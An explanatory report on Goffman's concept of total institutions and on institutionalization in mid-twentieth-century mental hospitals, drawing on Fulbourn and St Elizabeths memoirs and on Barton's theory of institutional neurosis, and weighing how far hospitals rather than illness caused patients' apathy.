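# Total institutions and institutionalization in asylums and prisons

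## What is a total institution, and what does it mean to be institutionalized?

From the nineteenth century until well into the twentieth, Western countries housed many people with severe mental illness in asylums, which were large hospitals, usually some way outside town. Some patients stayed for months and others for the rest of their lives. Sociologists class these hospitals with prisons, barracks and monasteries as total institutions, places where many people in a similar situation live and work under one authority and a fixed routine, cut off from wider society. Patients who stayed for years often became apathetic and dependent, lost the skills of everyday life and did not want to leave. Psychiatrists came to call these patients institutionalized, and they have long disagreed about how much of the change the hospital caused.

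Memoirs by staff and patients, mostly about British and Irish hospitals in the 1950s and 1960s, contain enough detail to reconstruct an ordinary day on a long-stay ward. The reconstruction is a composite and may not match any single ward exactly.

Staff woke the patients from six in the morning. Wellcome Collection's *Corridors* describes patients without tobacco already going from ward to ward by then, trying to get a cigarette from others on their way from the dormitory to the day room. The University of Queensland's *Memories of another era* describes dormitories with up to 100 beds packed closely in rows. At Fulbourn, a mental hospital outside Cambridge, patients did not own the clothes they wore. The psychiatrist David Clark recalled in *The Story of a Mental Hospital* that when he took over there in 1953, staff on some women's wards would tip a basket of underwear onto the floor and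 leave the women to fight over what fitted. Nurses shaved the men once a week and counted the cutlery after every meal in case someone had kept a knife.

Patients who could work went out in gangs. At Fulbourn about ten men did the heavy farm work, others dug ditches for the hospital engineer, and women hauled soiled sheets in the laundry, peeled vegetables by the tub or knelt on boards to scrub the corridors. Those who stayed behind had the day room, where patients smoked, ate, met visitors and watched television. One witness in *Life, change and charisma*, which gathers memories of British psychiatric hospitals, remembered it as crowded, never still and short of comfortable seats. An anonymous staff memoir that the journalist Rosita Boland published in *‘Isolated from the mainstream’* describes a day room in January 1955 at Portrane, an Irish hospital with 1,800 patients. A man of about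 eighty half trots up to the head attendant, asks for tobacco, gets a piece cut from a slab and goes back to his usual corner.

A recollection of St Audry's Hospital in Hektoen International (2021) describes how staff served the sedative paraldehyde before dinner, with fruit juice in shot glasses, and called it "cocktail time". Everyone then went back to the dormitory. A patient could get through a day like that making almost no decisions.

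### Goffman's definition

*Extracts from Erving Goffman*, which includes passages from the sociologist's 1961 book *Asylums*, contrasts total institutions with ordinary life. Outside, most people sleep, work and play in different places, with different companions and under different authorities, with no overall plan. In a total institution, the barriers between these three activities break down. Goffman identified four features of such institutions.

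In a total institution, all of life goes on in one place under one authority. At Fulbourn, the superintendent who drew up the list of patients ready for discharge also decided whether a man could go out digging with the engineer's gang. People do each activity alongside many others, and staff treat them all alike. Officials impose a timetable in which each activity leads into the next at a set time. For many years only one patient at Fulbourn had permission to own a watch, which he needed to wake the superintendent with a cup of tea. All the enforced activities belong to a single official plan, which supposedly serves the institution's stated purpose.

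Each of these features also occurs elsewhere on its own. A farm family may live and work inside one fence, but as Goffman pointed out, nobody directs its members through the day as a group. He also stressed the split between a small staff and the large group they manage, whom he called inmates whether they were patients, prisoners or residents. The inmates live in the institution, while the staff often work an eight-hour day and belong to the world outside.

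He sorted total institutions into five rough groups:

- homes for people whom others regard as incapable but harmless, such as the blind, the aged, orphans and the poor
- places for people who supposedly cannot look after themselves and pose a threat they do not intend, such as tuberculosis sanatoria, leprosaria and mental hospitals
- places that protect the community from people it sees as deliberate dangers, such as jails, penitentiaries, prisoner-of-war camps and concentration camps
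- places organized around a task, such as barracks, ships, boarding schools, work camps and, for the servants, large country houses
- religious retreats, such as abbeys, convents and monasteries

The institutions on the list, which include a convent and a concentration camp, are grouped by how they organize the day. The definition doesn't require cruelty or compulsion, so it covers monks who take vows as well as prisoners sent by a court. This makes the concept useful here, because it leaves open whether harm comes from the organization itself or only from the things that often go with it.

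The concept is also less precise than people who borrow it tend to assume. In *Total institutions*, Jones and Fowles (1984) read it as an ideal type, a deliberately pure description that real places can be measured against but will never match exactly. They add that no institution can close itself off completely, since staff, visitors, inspectors, supplies and rubbish all cross the boundary. At Fulbourn, a patient named William cycled into Cambridge every day to run errands. If a study finds harm in one "total institution", the result may therefore not apply to another, because hospitals and prisons differ in how closed they are.

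### How many people lived this way

Asylum populations peaked in the mid-1950s. Official counts put about 559,000 patients in state and county mental hospitals in the United States in 1955, and about 150,000 in mental hospitals in England and Wales in 1954, or roughly one person in every 300 in each case. Some hospitals had as many people as a small town. The one in Washington, D.C., where Goffman did his fieldwork in 1955–6, had over 7,000 inmates, according to Chow and Priebe (2013) in *Understanding psychiatric institutionalization*. Deinstitutionalization, in which these hospitals were closed or shrunk and their patients moved to other settings, began in the same decade. Chow and Priebe report that more than half a million long-stay patients have since been discharged in the United States and the United Kingdom.

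Not all of these people were there to be treated for mental illness. In *A Personal Memoir of the State Hospitals of the 1950s*, a former attendant recalled American state hospitals that also served as nursing homes, orphanages and shelters for the physically ill poor. A 1963 census in England and Wales found 123,744 patients in psychiatric beds, of whom 47,782 (39 percent) were over sixty-five. Asylum patients therefore went in for very different reasons, and some would have been frail, poor or alone wherever they lived.

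### Schizophrenia and negative symptoms

Most of the long-stay patients researchers later studied had been diagnosed with schizophrenia, a severe mental illness that usually begins in early adulthood. Its best-known symptoms are hearing voices, fixed false beliefs, and disorganized speech. Psychiatrists call these positive symptoms because they are added to ordinary experience. The negative symptoms are losses: people show little emotion in their face and voice, say little, have little motivation, and withdraw from company. Negative symptoms can appear before a person first enters a hospital and can persist after the voices have faded.

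Institutionalization looks much like negative symptoms. A former patient wrote in *Kept in the Background* that he or she could confirm the common observation that long-stay patients become apathetic and "behave mechanically at set periods of each and every day". Clark noticed a patient called Hugh on the Fulbourn farm. Hugh had come in fifteen years earlier as a confused adolescent with hallucinations, had never had any specific treatment, and now did more work than any two other men. When Clark tried to talk to him, he turned away and mumbled. Clark's account doesn't establish whether this was a negative symptom, the effect of fifteen years on the wards, or a shy farmhand's response to a superintendent.

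Observers at the time could mistake the effects of the hospital for signs of illness. Staff at Fulbourn took patients' ill-fitting clothes for self-neglect, although the patients had no clothes of their own. They also took bulging pockets and overstuffed handbags for a sign of mental disorder. Clark thought this was sometimes correct, but more often patients carried everything they valued because most had no locker or drawer. Doctors who expect illness to explain behavior will tend to attribute some of the hospital's effects to it, and critics of hospitals can just as easily attribute effects of illness to the hospital.

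The suspicion that hospitals caused some of their patients' symptoms predates Goffman's work. In 1939 the American psychiatrist Abraham Myerson wrote of a "prison stupor" that ordinary hospital care added to the patient's original illness. Twenty years later Russell Barton named the condition institutional neurosis and described it as a disorder with its own causes and cure.

### Four meanings of "institutionalization"

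By then the word already had several meanings. Chow and Priebe reviewed 61 papers from eleven Western countries, published between 1961 and 2012, to find out what psychiatrists meant by it, and found four.

One meaning of institutionalization is the physical institution, including its walls, locked doors, and distance from town. Another is the law and policy under which a person can be held or treated against their will. Such restrictions continued after the asylums, and Chow and Priebe cite a 2002 study in which 22 of 87 acute wards in London kept their doors permanently locked. Other papers use the term for a relationship in which the clinician is responsible for the patient's safety and makes decisions on the patient's behalf. On that view, a person living in their own flat under the close attention of an outreach team could count as institutionalized. The remaining meaning is the patient's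 adaptation to care. People come to depend on services, lose the confidence to make decisions, and may be unable to manage everyday demands after they leave.

From here on, "institutionalization" means only this adaptation: the apathy, dependence and loss of everyday skills that can follow a long stay. This report calls placing someone in an institution "admission" or "confinement". The distinction matters because confinement may cause the adaptation, and using one word for both assumes that it does.

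In their review, Chow and Priebe left out studies of older adults, children and people with intellectual disabilities, who together filled a good share of the beds. They also found that after the 1960s only a small share of papers dealt with patients' adaptation, so much of the research on it describes hospitals that have since closed or changed greatly.

Another case in their review shows why reluctance to leave should not be assumed to be a sign of damage. Samuel spent 36 years in a large mental hospital in Northern Ireland, the first 25 as an involuntary patient. He then refused discharge, used the hospital as a lodging house, did gardening jobs for people from his church, and was happy with his life. Confinement may have left him unable to want anything else, or he may have judged this life better than the others available to a single man of his age and means. A count of patients who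 "did not want to leave" would not distinguish between these explanations.

### Routine choice, self-direction and everything else

Samuel's case depends on the difference between routine choice and self-direction. Routine choice is control over small daily matters, such as when to eat, wash or sleep, or whether to make a cup of tea. Self-direction is control over the course of one's life, such as where to live, what work to do and whether to leave.

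A long-stay ward took away both routine choice and self-direction, but a person can have one without much of the other. Ernest, another Fulbourn patient, looked after the engineer's tools in a hut in the yard, where he had cleared some rubble and grown roses. He seems to have run his own day. He showed no sign of mental disorder in conversation, and one doctor tried to discharge him, but the engineer and the ward staff valued him as a worker and blocked the discharge. Ernest had a fair amount of routine choice and very little self-direction. A monk's situation is nearly the reverse. He gets up, eats and prays when the bell rings, but he chose that life and, in most modern orders, can leave it.

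Confinement removed a good deal besides control:

- Company. Inmates could not choose whom they lived among, and relatives often stopped visiting.
- Work. Patients lost their own jobs and wages, and what replaced them ranged, in Clark's judgment, from "dreary, degrading peonage" to responsible work that brought a man honor inside the hospital.
- Privacy. For the yearly physical examination Clark would walk into a dormitory full of people lying naked on their beds.
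- Possessions. Patients could have no money, knife or key, and staff searched the few things they carried.
- Status. A charge nurse would introduce a patient to the superintendent, at the start of an interview, as "a lying treacherous little sneak".
- Safety. When a husband complained that nurses had beaten his wife and dragged her by the hair, Clark felt sure the nurses were lying to him, and let them off with a warning.

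These losses are hard to separate because people suffered them together, often on the same afternoon and often while seriously ill. Another of Clark's patients, Jack, had epilepsy and had been at Fulbourn for twenty years, where he was the strongest man on the engineer's gang. He never heard from his family. One day he got talking to a man from his village who was delivering gravel, and learned that his mother had died three years before. He cut his throat and nearly died. The superintendent at the time was furious and banned him from the gang. For about a year Jack sat scowling in an armchair on the disturbed ward, refusing to do anything. A visitor would have seen a withdrawn, idle, hostile long-stay patient.

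Clark let Jack go back to work, and Jack became cooperative and greeted him respectfully whenever they met. Work may not explain the change by itself, because by then Jack's brother and sisters had begun to visit him, the nurses were treating him better, and a doctor had listened to his story and trusted him to keep a promise. He still had no say over whether he lived at Fulbourn. Clark is also the only witness to the change, and he was reporting the result of his own decision.

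Comparing long-stay patients with people outside has the same problem on a larger scale, since the two groups differ in everything on the list and in illness as well. Yet the remedy depends on which difference does the damage. If it is idleness, a workshop would repair the damage even with the doors still locked. If it is ill-treatment, kinder staff would be enough. But if people decline because others run their lives, then a warm, safe, sociable place that made all the important decisions for its residents would harm them too. Telling these causes apart requires cases in which the differences do not all occur together: hospitals that gave similar patients different amounts to do, prisoners who lost their liberty but did not have schizophrenia, patients who left the ward but were still ill, and residents who lived in comfort but decided little.

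## How did Goffman think such places change the people in them?

Goffman thought that adults outside institutions rely on many small arrangements, such as their clothes, privacy and a say over their timetable, to show themselves and others that they run their own lives. A total institution removes most of these at once. He made this argument in *Asylums*, a book of four essays that draws on a year he spent among the patients of St Elizabeths, the federal mental hospital in Washington, D.C.

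### A year at St Elizabeths

Goffman arrived in 1955 on a fellowship from the National Institute of Mental Health. The hospital was already looking for a social scientist, though its managers wanted a study of efficiency and treatment outcomes. Goffman insisted on being free to report his findings uncensored. The psychiatrist Gambino, in *Erving Goffman's Asylums and Institutional Culture in the Mid-twentieth-century United States*, suspects from this insistence that Goffman planned a wide-ranging critique from the start.

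Goffman worked as an assistant to the athletic director, and only a few administrators knew what he was really doing. In the preface to the book, quoted in Preserved Stories' *In Asylums (1961) Goffman analyzes the inner workings of total institutions*, he says he told anyone who pressed him that he was a student of recreation and community life. He spent his days with patients, avoided socializing with staff and refused to carry a key. But he did not sleep on the wards, so he saw little of the nights, and he could go home whenever he liked.

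Goffman used no control group or statistics, did not count how many patients behaved in the ways he described, and did not follow them after discharge. Gambino could find no sign in the book that Goffman had interviewed patients systematically. Goffman admitted that his view was partisan. He said that earlier writers had nearly always taken the psychiatrist's side, and that he had arrived with no great respect for psychiatry. He proposes mechanisms by which a hospital could change people, but does not estimate how strong they are or how much of a patient's behavior they explain.

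He also claimed less than many readers suppose. The American Prospect (1991) said he argued that mental hospitals encourage and reinforce behavior that serves a person badly outside. It was replying to Rael Jean Isaac and Virginia Armat, who attacked the asylum's critics in a 1990 book and accused him of arguing that the hospitals cause mental illness. On the magazine's reading, a patient could be seriously ill and still have learned some of his odd habits on the ward.

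### From civilian to inmate

Goffman used the term "moral career" for the sequence of changes in how a person sees himself as he passes through an institution. A mental patient's career begins before he arrives, often with the feeling, justified or not, that the people closest to him have abandoned him. Goffman suggested that some new patients avoid conversation, or even seem "out of contact", because a polite exchange with another patient would confirm what they had become. A doctor could record the same behavior as a negative symptom. Goffman's explanation is plausible for some patients, but he had no way of checking which ones.

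Admission also cuts people off from their roles outside. A woman may be a mother, a bookkeeper and a choir member, and trouble in one role need not spoil the others. On the ward she is a patient all day, to everyone. Goffman called this role dispossession. He thought she might take up some of her roles again after release but could not recover the years in which she might have courted, raised children or advanced at work.

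Staff then process the newcomer. They may take a life history, weigh and fingerprint him, shave his head, examine him, watch him bathe and issue him with standard clothes and a number. Goffman called this "trimming" or "programming", because it turns a person into something the administration can handle by routine. He used "mortification" as the general name for all these assaults on a person's sense of who he is. Jones and Fowles go further than Goffman, arguing that administrative necessity is only the overt reason for these steps and that their real purpose is to strip the person of his roles. Goffman was more cautious, writing that institutions mortify the self "systematically, if often unintentionally", which allows that staff may only want complete records. The sociologist Becker (2007) points out in *The Politics of Presentation* that Goffman applied the term to trainee army officers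 as well as to mental patients.

Confiscating people's belongings has a similar effect. People use clothes, combs, cosmetics and razors to manage how they look to others, and Goffman called such things an "identity kit". Without it they cannot present themselves as they would like. The Fulbourn patients had no clothes of their own, so they had lost much of their kit.

Inmates also lose control over who sees and touches them, which Goffman called "contaminative exposure". Strangers read discreditable facts in patients' files, patients eat and sleep beside people they would have avoided, and visitors see them in a state they would have hidden. In some institutions, inmates have to confess their failings to a group. The worst examples come from concentration camps and political prisons, and they are little evidence of how often patients in an ordinary hospital suffered anything comparable.

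Inmates defend themselves against this treatment, and staff treat the defensive reaction to one imposition as grounds for the next, a process Goffman called looping. A man who has lost his clothes and privacy may sulk, swear under his breath or drop the usual signs of respect. Outside, he could do this after a dispute with his boss and nobody would write it down. On the ward, staff may record the sulking in his notes, and a nurse may move him to a stricter ward because of it, which gives him more reason to sulk. One patient at St Elizabeths tried to prevent this misreading by explaining himself in a hospital newspaper. "When I yell," he wrote, "I am not screaming at you personally", but at the world.

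Looping also occurs because the same staff oversee every part of the day. Outside, a worker can be sullen at the factory and cheerful at home without his foreman or his wife learning how he behaves in the other place. In an institution, staff can confront an inmate in one setting with what he did in another. For example, a patient who tells his doctor that he feels calm may have to explain a quarrel at breakfast.

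### Asking permission

Goffman explained the loss of routine choice by first describing how people arrange their time outside institutions. Someone puts off lunch for ten minutes to finish a job, or stops work early to eat with a friend. Each act is trivial, but fitting them together lets a person balance several needs, and nobody comments unless he gets in someone's way. Goffman called this a "personal economy of action".

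In a total institution, staff can regulate even small details of what people do. Goffman quoted a former inmate's account of a place where inmates had to put on their shirts at the shout of "One!" and their pants at "Two!", and were punished for dropping a shoe. Most hospitals were much less strict, but patients commonly had to ask before they could smoke, shave, use the toilet, make a telephone call, spend money or mail a letter.

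Goffman thought that having to ask staff for small things harmed patients in several ways. A patient who cannot count on getting a razor at three o'clock cannot plan to look presentable for a visitor at half past. Having to ask also puts an adult in a submissive position. And it lets an attendant tease the patient, question him, refuse, put him off or not notice him. Jones and Fowles mention inmates who had to beg for a glass of water or a light for a cigarette.

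A ward could therefore grant nearly every request and still do some of this damage. Goffman objected to people having to go through someone else to do small things for themselves. He described this loss of routine choice in detail, and thought it hurt because such acts show a person that he has some command over his world as a self-directing adult. Without them, he may feel that he has become a child again.

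A monk or an officer cadet gives up as much routine choice as a patient, and often more. Goffman recognized this and allowed that mortification, which usually causes acute distress, may relieve someone who is sick of his life or burdened with guilt. In *Institutional (e.g. prison) settings and mental health*, a commenter replying to Jordan makes the same point about prisons, where some newcomers submit to the admission routine under duress, some passively, and some willingly because it solves problems they had outside. The same rule about shaving may therefore do different amounts of harm to a conscript, a novice and a committed patient, but *Asylums* has no data showing how much it harms each.

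Goffman added that the rules intrude most at the beginning, before inmates come to follow them without thinking. This could mean that people adjust and the harm passes, or that they stop planning small things for themselves. In the second case, they would look content to a visitor but seem helpless when they were discharged.

### Privileges

Goffman described a privilege system with three parts: the house rules, a short list of rewards for obedience, and punishments for disobedience. Most of the rewards are things the inmate took for granted before admission, such as choosing how he has his coffee or when he lights a cigarette. Once the institution has taken these rights away, staff can offer them back as privileges in return for obedience.

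Goffman thought it was peculiar for total institutions to reward and punish adults for specific acts on the spot, as parents do with children and trainers do with animals. Outside, adults who fall short usually suffer indirect consequences, like losing a customer or a friend. In a total institution, almost any employee may discipline almost any inmate. Goffman called this "echelon" authority, and it makes a penalty for any given lapse much more likely than outside. Rewards may include an earlier release. In mental hospitals, they also depend on where a patient sleeps, because better wards allow more freedom, and staff can move patients to better or worse ones.

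This helps to explain why small comforts mattered so much on long-stay wards. Goffman noticed inmates who spent much of the day thinking about some minor satisfaction, and he believed that regaining it restored a link with the life they had lost. The British patients who hunted for cigarettes early in the morning would fit his description, but so would any poor, addicted smoker. Tobacco was scarce and the patients had little money. If they had had plenty of cigarettes, they might not have hunted for them, even under the same ward rules.

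The system has outlasted the asylums in some places. Klepikova's *Residential Care Institutions for People with Disabilities in Russia* describes homes for people with intellectual disabilities where staff still control residents with punishments and privileges. In these homes, residents live in crowded rooms with little privacy, and all follow the same timetable.

### How inmates adapted

Goffman described four ways inmates adapt to such a place, and noted that the same person may use different ones at different times.

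- Withdrawal. The inmate stops paying attention to anything beyond his immediate surroundings. Psychiatrists might call this regression. Goffman thought that, given the effort it took to bring someone out of it, it was often irreversible in practice.
- Defiance, which he called the intransigent line. The inmate openly refuses to cooperate. This is usually an early and temporary phase.
- Colonization. The inmate treats the part of the world he can reach inside as though it were all of it, and builds a stable, fairly contented life there.
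- Conversion. He adopts the staff's view of him and tries to act the perfect inmate.

Jones and Fowles describe colonized inmates as people who pay lip service to the system while they wait for independence. Their description leaves out the contentment that Goffman described, which made other people uneasy. Fellow inmates might accuse a colonized man of never having had it so good, and staff might suspect him of taking advantage of them.

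Withdrawal and colonization can each be mistaken for institutionalization, because a withdrawn patient is apathetic and a colonized patient does not want to leave. But a colonized patient may be energetic and shrewd. Samuel, who refused discharge in Northern Ireland, sounds like a colonized patient. Goffman also observed that some poor patients had spent their earlier lives in orphanages, reformatories and jails, and treated the hospital as one more institution whose ways they already knew.

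*Mental patients' attitudes toward hospitalization* reports on 187 chronically ill patients in the aftercare program of an American state hospital. Clinicians judged whether each patient preferred to live in the hospital or in the community, and their judgments strongly predicted who returned over the next year and how many days they spent in the hospital. But the clinicians may have been more willing to readmit patients they thought wanted to come back. Like Samuel's refusal, the result also doesn't explain where the preference came from.

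Goffman thought most inmates did what some of them called "playing it cool" rather than settling into any one of the four ways of adapting. They cooperated when it helped them, kept on good terms with other inmates, broke rules quietly, and tried to get out with as little damage as possible. If he was right, withdrawn patients were extreme cases rather than typical inmates.

Much of playing it cool consists of what Goffman called secondary adjustments, by which inmates get forbidden satisfactions, or get permitted ones by forbidden means, without directly challenging the staff. At St Elizabeths these ranged from banging a cup on a table to running a small business in candy and cigarettes. He called these practices collectively the "underlife" of the institution. They depended partly on geography. Patients knew which areas were off limits, which were open under the usual supervision, and which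 "free places" staff seldom bothered with. They sometimes went to a free place just to get away from the staff and the noise, and Goffman noticed a feeling of relaxation and self-determination there that some wards lacked.

*On the concept of Total Institution* (Serpa, 2018) likewise concludes that people find or create some room for autonomy even in extreme situations. That autonomy is usually limited. A patient who sells cigarettes, for example, still cannot decide where to live, and a nurse can shut down his business. But for a few hours each day he deals with customers, manages stock and makes decisions, which takes skills he has no occasion to use in the official routine. He would probably keep those skills better than a patient who only obeys.

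### The home world

Inmates arrive at a total institution with a way of life they have taken for granted, which Goffman called their home world. He argued that the institution keeps up "a particular kind of tension" between the home world and the inside, rather than trying to win inmates over from the home world completely. Staff use that tension to manage people. A weekend pass, for example, is an incentive only to someone who still wants to be elsewhere. Goffman wrote that being "in" has no full meaning for an inmate apart from what "getting out" means to him. He denied that the institution replaces a person's old culture with its own, though readers often take *Asylums* to mean this.

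Goffman listed homes for orphans among the total institutions, but a child who has lived in one since birth has no earlier way of life to lose. He conceded that this was a reason to leave orphanages out, except to the extent that the children somehow absorb a picture of the outside world while the institution denies that world to them.

A similar difficulty arises with the patients who stayed longest. After twenty years, a man's parents may be dead, his job gone and his street demolished. If the tension between his old life and the institution has faded, so has part of the mechanism Goffman described. The man might then suffer less from confinement than he did in his first month, yet be less able to leave. Goffman's account works best for people who still compare the institution with a life they remember and expect to return to.

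He also thought that some of the damage would pass. He borrowed the word "disculturation" for the loss of everyday skills during a long stay. Jones and Fowles describe this as a process so powerful that a person may be incapable of normal living when he goes home. In *Asylums*, however, Goffman wrote "temporarily incapable", and only of "certain features" of daily life. Most summaries omit this qualification, though a reading passage in Varsity Tutors' *Context-Dependent Meaning of Words in Social Science / History Passages Practice Test* keeps it. Goffman supposed that soon after release people forget much of what life was like inside and again take for granted the things they had once worked for as privileges, and that their bitterness tends to fade.

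Goffman thought that a former inmate's lowered social position often lasts. Employers and neighbors may treat a former mental patient or prisoner with suspicion for years. An inmate also often leaves just when he has learned how the institution works, so he moves from the top of a small world to the bottom of a large one. Someone who fails outside may therefore not have lost any ability. However, Goffman did not study inmates after their release, so his remarks on recovery are conjecture.

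### Was he fair to the hospital?

The hospital that Gambino reconstructs from patients' writings and staff records is livelier than the one in *Asylums*. An internal survey in 1958 found 28 therapy groups. Patients ran two newspapers, in which they complained about losing the vote and not being allowed to see their own medical records. By 1956 they had also formed about a dozen patient governments. The first began in the division for people sent by the criminal courts, when patients at a weekly ward meeting unexpectedly elected officers and adopted parliamentary procedure.

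Goffman knew about much of this and explained it away. He treated group therapy as indoctrination and the newspapers as house organs, and he thought patient government let people air complaints in return for accepting the staff's idea of them. His argument is weak here because, if he counted obedience as evidence of control, and complaints, elected councils and dance classes as subtler evidence of it, it is hard to see what a patient could have done to count against the theory. Patients who took part described these activities differently, and one told a reporter, "When I dance, I'm somebody."

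But the new activities did not give patients back much control over their own lives. By 1958, patients who wanted more privileges could put their case to a board of other patients, which made a recommendation to the medical staff, who decided. In the 1960s, the men in the court division organized and won easier visiting rules, a circulating library and a parole ward. These were real gains, but most of them concerned how people lived inside, and staff kept the final say.

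Gambino concedes that the patients who wrote for newspapers were unlikely to be the ones who best fitted Goffman's description, and that the reforms reached acute wards more than wards for patients who had been there for years without improving. St Elizabeths also spent more per patient than nearly any other hospital in the country. Goffman once watched patients from good wards perform a public re-enactment of the bad conditions of the past, and remarked that equally bad conditions still existed a few buildings away.

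Researchers returned to the hospital in the 1970s. *Asylums revisited* reports that they found both the institutionalization and the secondary adjustments Goffman had described about twenty years earlier. They questioned whether institutionalization necessarily led to the adjustments, and suggested that institutional care might be the best choice for some patients. So his descriptions held up better than his explanation, although finding the same behavior in the same hospital does not show that it was common elsewhere.

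Mechanic (1989), in *Remembering Erving Goffman*, concluded that surveys of patients consistently fail to reproduce Goffman's picture of the hospital. Many patients saw it as a refuge, though they confirmed what he said about stigma. This is a serious objection because Goffman had set out to describe the hospital as its inmates experienced it.

Goffman might have answered that satisfied patients had been converted. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* allows a rough check of this. Researchers interviewed 433 psychiatric patients within two days of admission and 267 of them again four to eight weeks after discharge. Of 64 who had first said they did not need to be in the hospital, 33 later thought they had needed it. Yet patients felt just as coerced as before, and their attitudes to hospitalization had not become more positive. Thorough converts would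 presumably have changed their minds about that too. It seems more likely that people can judge that they needed help and still resent how they got it. However, the hospital had sent these patients home, and most patients at St Elizabeths also stayed only weeks or months. A survey of everyone who passes through a hospital therefore reveals little about the minority who stayed for decades and became apathetic, some of whom would have been unable to answer an interviewer.

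Later hospitals fit the model less well. In *The permeable institution* (2006), Alan Quirk, Paul Lelliott and Clive Seale described three acute psychiatric wards they had observed in London. Patients came and went, kept in touch with people outside, and could be hard for a newcomer to tell from the staff. The researchers thought this openness reduced the risk of institutionalization, but it also let in drugs and unwelcome visitors.

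Goffman's defenders reply that he never set out to describe an average hospital. Gambino, despite his criticism, suggests that *Asylums* is best read as a study of the concept of the total institution. Archibald, Kelly and Adorjan (2015), in *From Total Institution to Status Bloodbath*, acknowledge that other sociologists call his methods sloppy, and present him as a comparative researcher who built theory from cases. Becker thinks comparison was Goffman's purpose. Describing convents and prisons together in neutral words let Goffman avoid the assumptions built into terms like "mental illness" and ask what all these places had in common.

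This is a fair defense of the concept, but a type cannot show how many patients a real hospital damaged, or how badly, and readers have often used *Asylums* as though it did. The comparison led Goffman to a definite claim about causes. Monasteries justify their assaults on the self as good for the soul, and armies justify theirs as necessary for fighting, but Goffman thought the true source in every case was the effort to manage many people in a small space "with a small expenditure of resources". If he was right, much of the harm comes from managing people cheaply and in bulk, and a hospital with more staff, more room and fewer patients should do less harm even if its doctors still made all the important decisions.

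## Is institutional neurosis a condition of its own or part of the illness?

In *Institutional Neurosis* (1959), published two years before *Asylums*, the British psychiatrist Russell Barton described what he thought long-stay hospitals did to people. He presented it as a medical disorder that staff could treat. If he was right, a patient could have schizophrenia and also a condition caused by the hospital, and staff could cure that condition even if the schizophrenia never went away.

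### Where Barton got the idea

In May 1945 Barton was one of 96 London medical students who went to the newly liberated concentration camp at Belsen to look after the weakest survivors. *An Anniversary* (Hilton and Jones, 2020) describes people who were emaciated and apathetic, some wandering aimlessly. The students fed them with a spoon, or through the spout of a teapot if necessary. Those without serious infections put on weight, and morale improved. Barton said that Belsen influenced his work for decades, and in a 1968 magazine article he outraged readers by comparing how the camp was run with how British mental hospitals were run.

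Belsen is weak evidence about the effects of institutions because the survivors were starving and many had typhus. Either would make a person apathetic even without rules or routine.

Barton's later experience is more relevant. He worked at Shenley, a mental hospital in Hertfordshire where half of the 2,000 patients lived in locked blocks. Lindsay Hurst, a colleague there, recalled in his obituary of Barton (Rollin and Hurst, *Russell William Andrew Charles Barton*, 2003) that Barton got wards unlocked and encouraged patients with chronic schizophrenia to occupy themselves in small groups. In 1960, the year after his book came out, Barton took charge of Severalls in Essex. Hilton and Jones say it was a particularly bad hospital and that he made it one of the best.

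### The syndrome and its name

Barton (1976), in the third edition of *Institutional Neurosis*, describes patients who are apathetic and submissive, show no initiative and lose interest in anything that is not personal and immediate. They take no interest in the future, let their habits and standards slip, lose their individuality, and accept that their lives will not change. Some show no resentment even at harsh or unfair orders from staff, and some develop a characteristic posture and way of walking.

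Barton chose "neurosis" because these patients could still tell reality from fantasy, and psychiatrists then used "psychosis" for disorders in which a person loses touch with reality. Jha (1972), in *Institutional neurosis*, explains that the word was descriptive and implied no theory about unconscious conflicts. "Institutional" referred to where doctors had first generally recognized the condition, and did not mean that every inmate developed it or that it never occurred elsewhere.

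Barton also chose the name for a practical purpose. In the second edition of *Institutional Neurosis*, Barton (1966) reclassifies the syndrome from a process to a disease so that the public will deal with it as they do other diseases. Jones and Fowles therefore treat him as a reformer who used his observations to improve care and did not claim to have discovered a new neurotic illness. So his choice of name doesn't settle whether the condition is separate from schizophrenia.

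### Seven causes, later eight

Barton listed seven factors in the hospital environment, and by 1976 he had added brutality. He considered the cause of the syndrome uncertain, describing the factors only as "associated" with it, and he matched each one with a treatment. The last column of this table sorts the factors by whether they take away a patient's control, which Barton did not do.

| Factor | Barton's treatment | Does it concern choice? |
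|---|---|---|
| Lost contact with the outside world | Re-establish contacts | Not in itself, since relatives may simply stop coming |
| Enforced idleness | A full daily program of occupation, recreation and social events | Partly: patients had little to do and no say in the matter |
| Bossy staff | Change the attitude of staff | Yes, mostly routine choice |
| Loss of friends, possessions and personal events | Make it possible to have them again | Partly: possessions allow routine choice, but losing a friend is a different kind of harm |
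| Drugs | Reduce them | No: a sedative makes people drowsy whoever decides on the dose |
| Ward atmosphere | Make wards homely, friendly and permissive | Partly: a permissive ward gives choice, but a homely one need not |
| Lost prospects outside | Make patients aware of housing, work and friends they could have | Yes, self-direction |
| Brutality, browbeating and teasing (added by 1976) | Stamp it out | Not in itself |

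Only two of the eight factors, bossy staff and lost prospects, mainly concern who makes the decisions. A hospital could correct most of the others while its doctors still decided where every patient lived.

Barton used "personal events" to mean occasions that belong to one person's life, such as a birthday, which can easily go unnoticed on a ward of eighty people. He used "atmosphere" to mean more than decoration, and complained that visiting committees wrote glowing reports on well-decorated wards where patients' psychological and social care was atrocious. His late addition of brutality to the factors probably reflects the inquiries into the English hospitals Farleigh, Whittingham and South Ockendon, which reported between 1971 and 1974 and established that staff had ill-treated patients.

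### Fourteen hours a day

Barton's remedy for idleness was useful occupations, recreations and social events "14 hours a day, 7 days a week". A patient who slept eight hours a night would have had two hours a day to himself. Staff drew up the program, and it was the kind of imposed timetable Goffman described, though the activities were more interesting than sitting in a day room.

If patients became livelier under such a program, it would most likely be because they had needed something to do. The program gave them little choice, so their improvement would not show that they had needed more of it, and might even suggest that choice did not matter much.

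But along with the timetable, Barton wanted more permissive wards and less bossy staff, and both changes would have given patients back some routine choice. He also wanted doctors to cut drug doses, which could wake a patient up within days. A hospital that followed the whole book would have changed eight things at about the same time, so nobody could tell from the result which of them had worked. His remedy for lost prospects is also more modest than it looks. Telling a man he could have a room and a job in town gives him a reason to want to leave, but the doctor still decides whether he goes.

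Rollin recalls a heated debate in *The Lancet* in 1963 over whether the dramatic figures at Severalls hospital came from patients getting better or from Barton's personal policy on discharge. A superintendent who believes that hospitals make people ill has good reason to send patients home sooner, whether or not they have improved. Hurst attributes much of the clinical improvement at Severalls to the industrial work that Barton introduced, and Rollin uses the maxim "No work is a dangerous occupation" to sum up the whole thesis.

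### The same picture from other causes

The main objection to institutional neurosis is that a patient can match Barton's description for reasons that have little to do with the ward. Barton knew this and discussed differential diagnosis, which means telling a disorder apart from others that resemble it.

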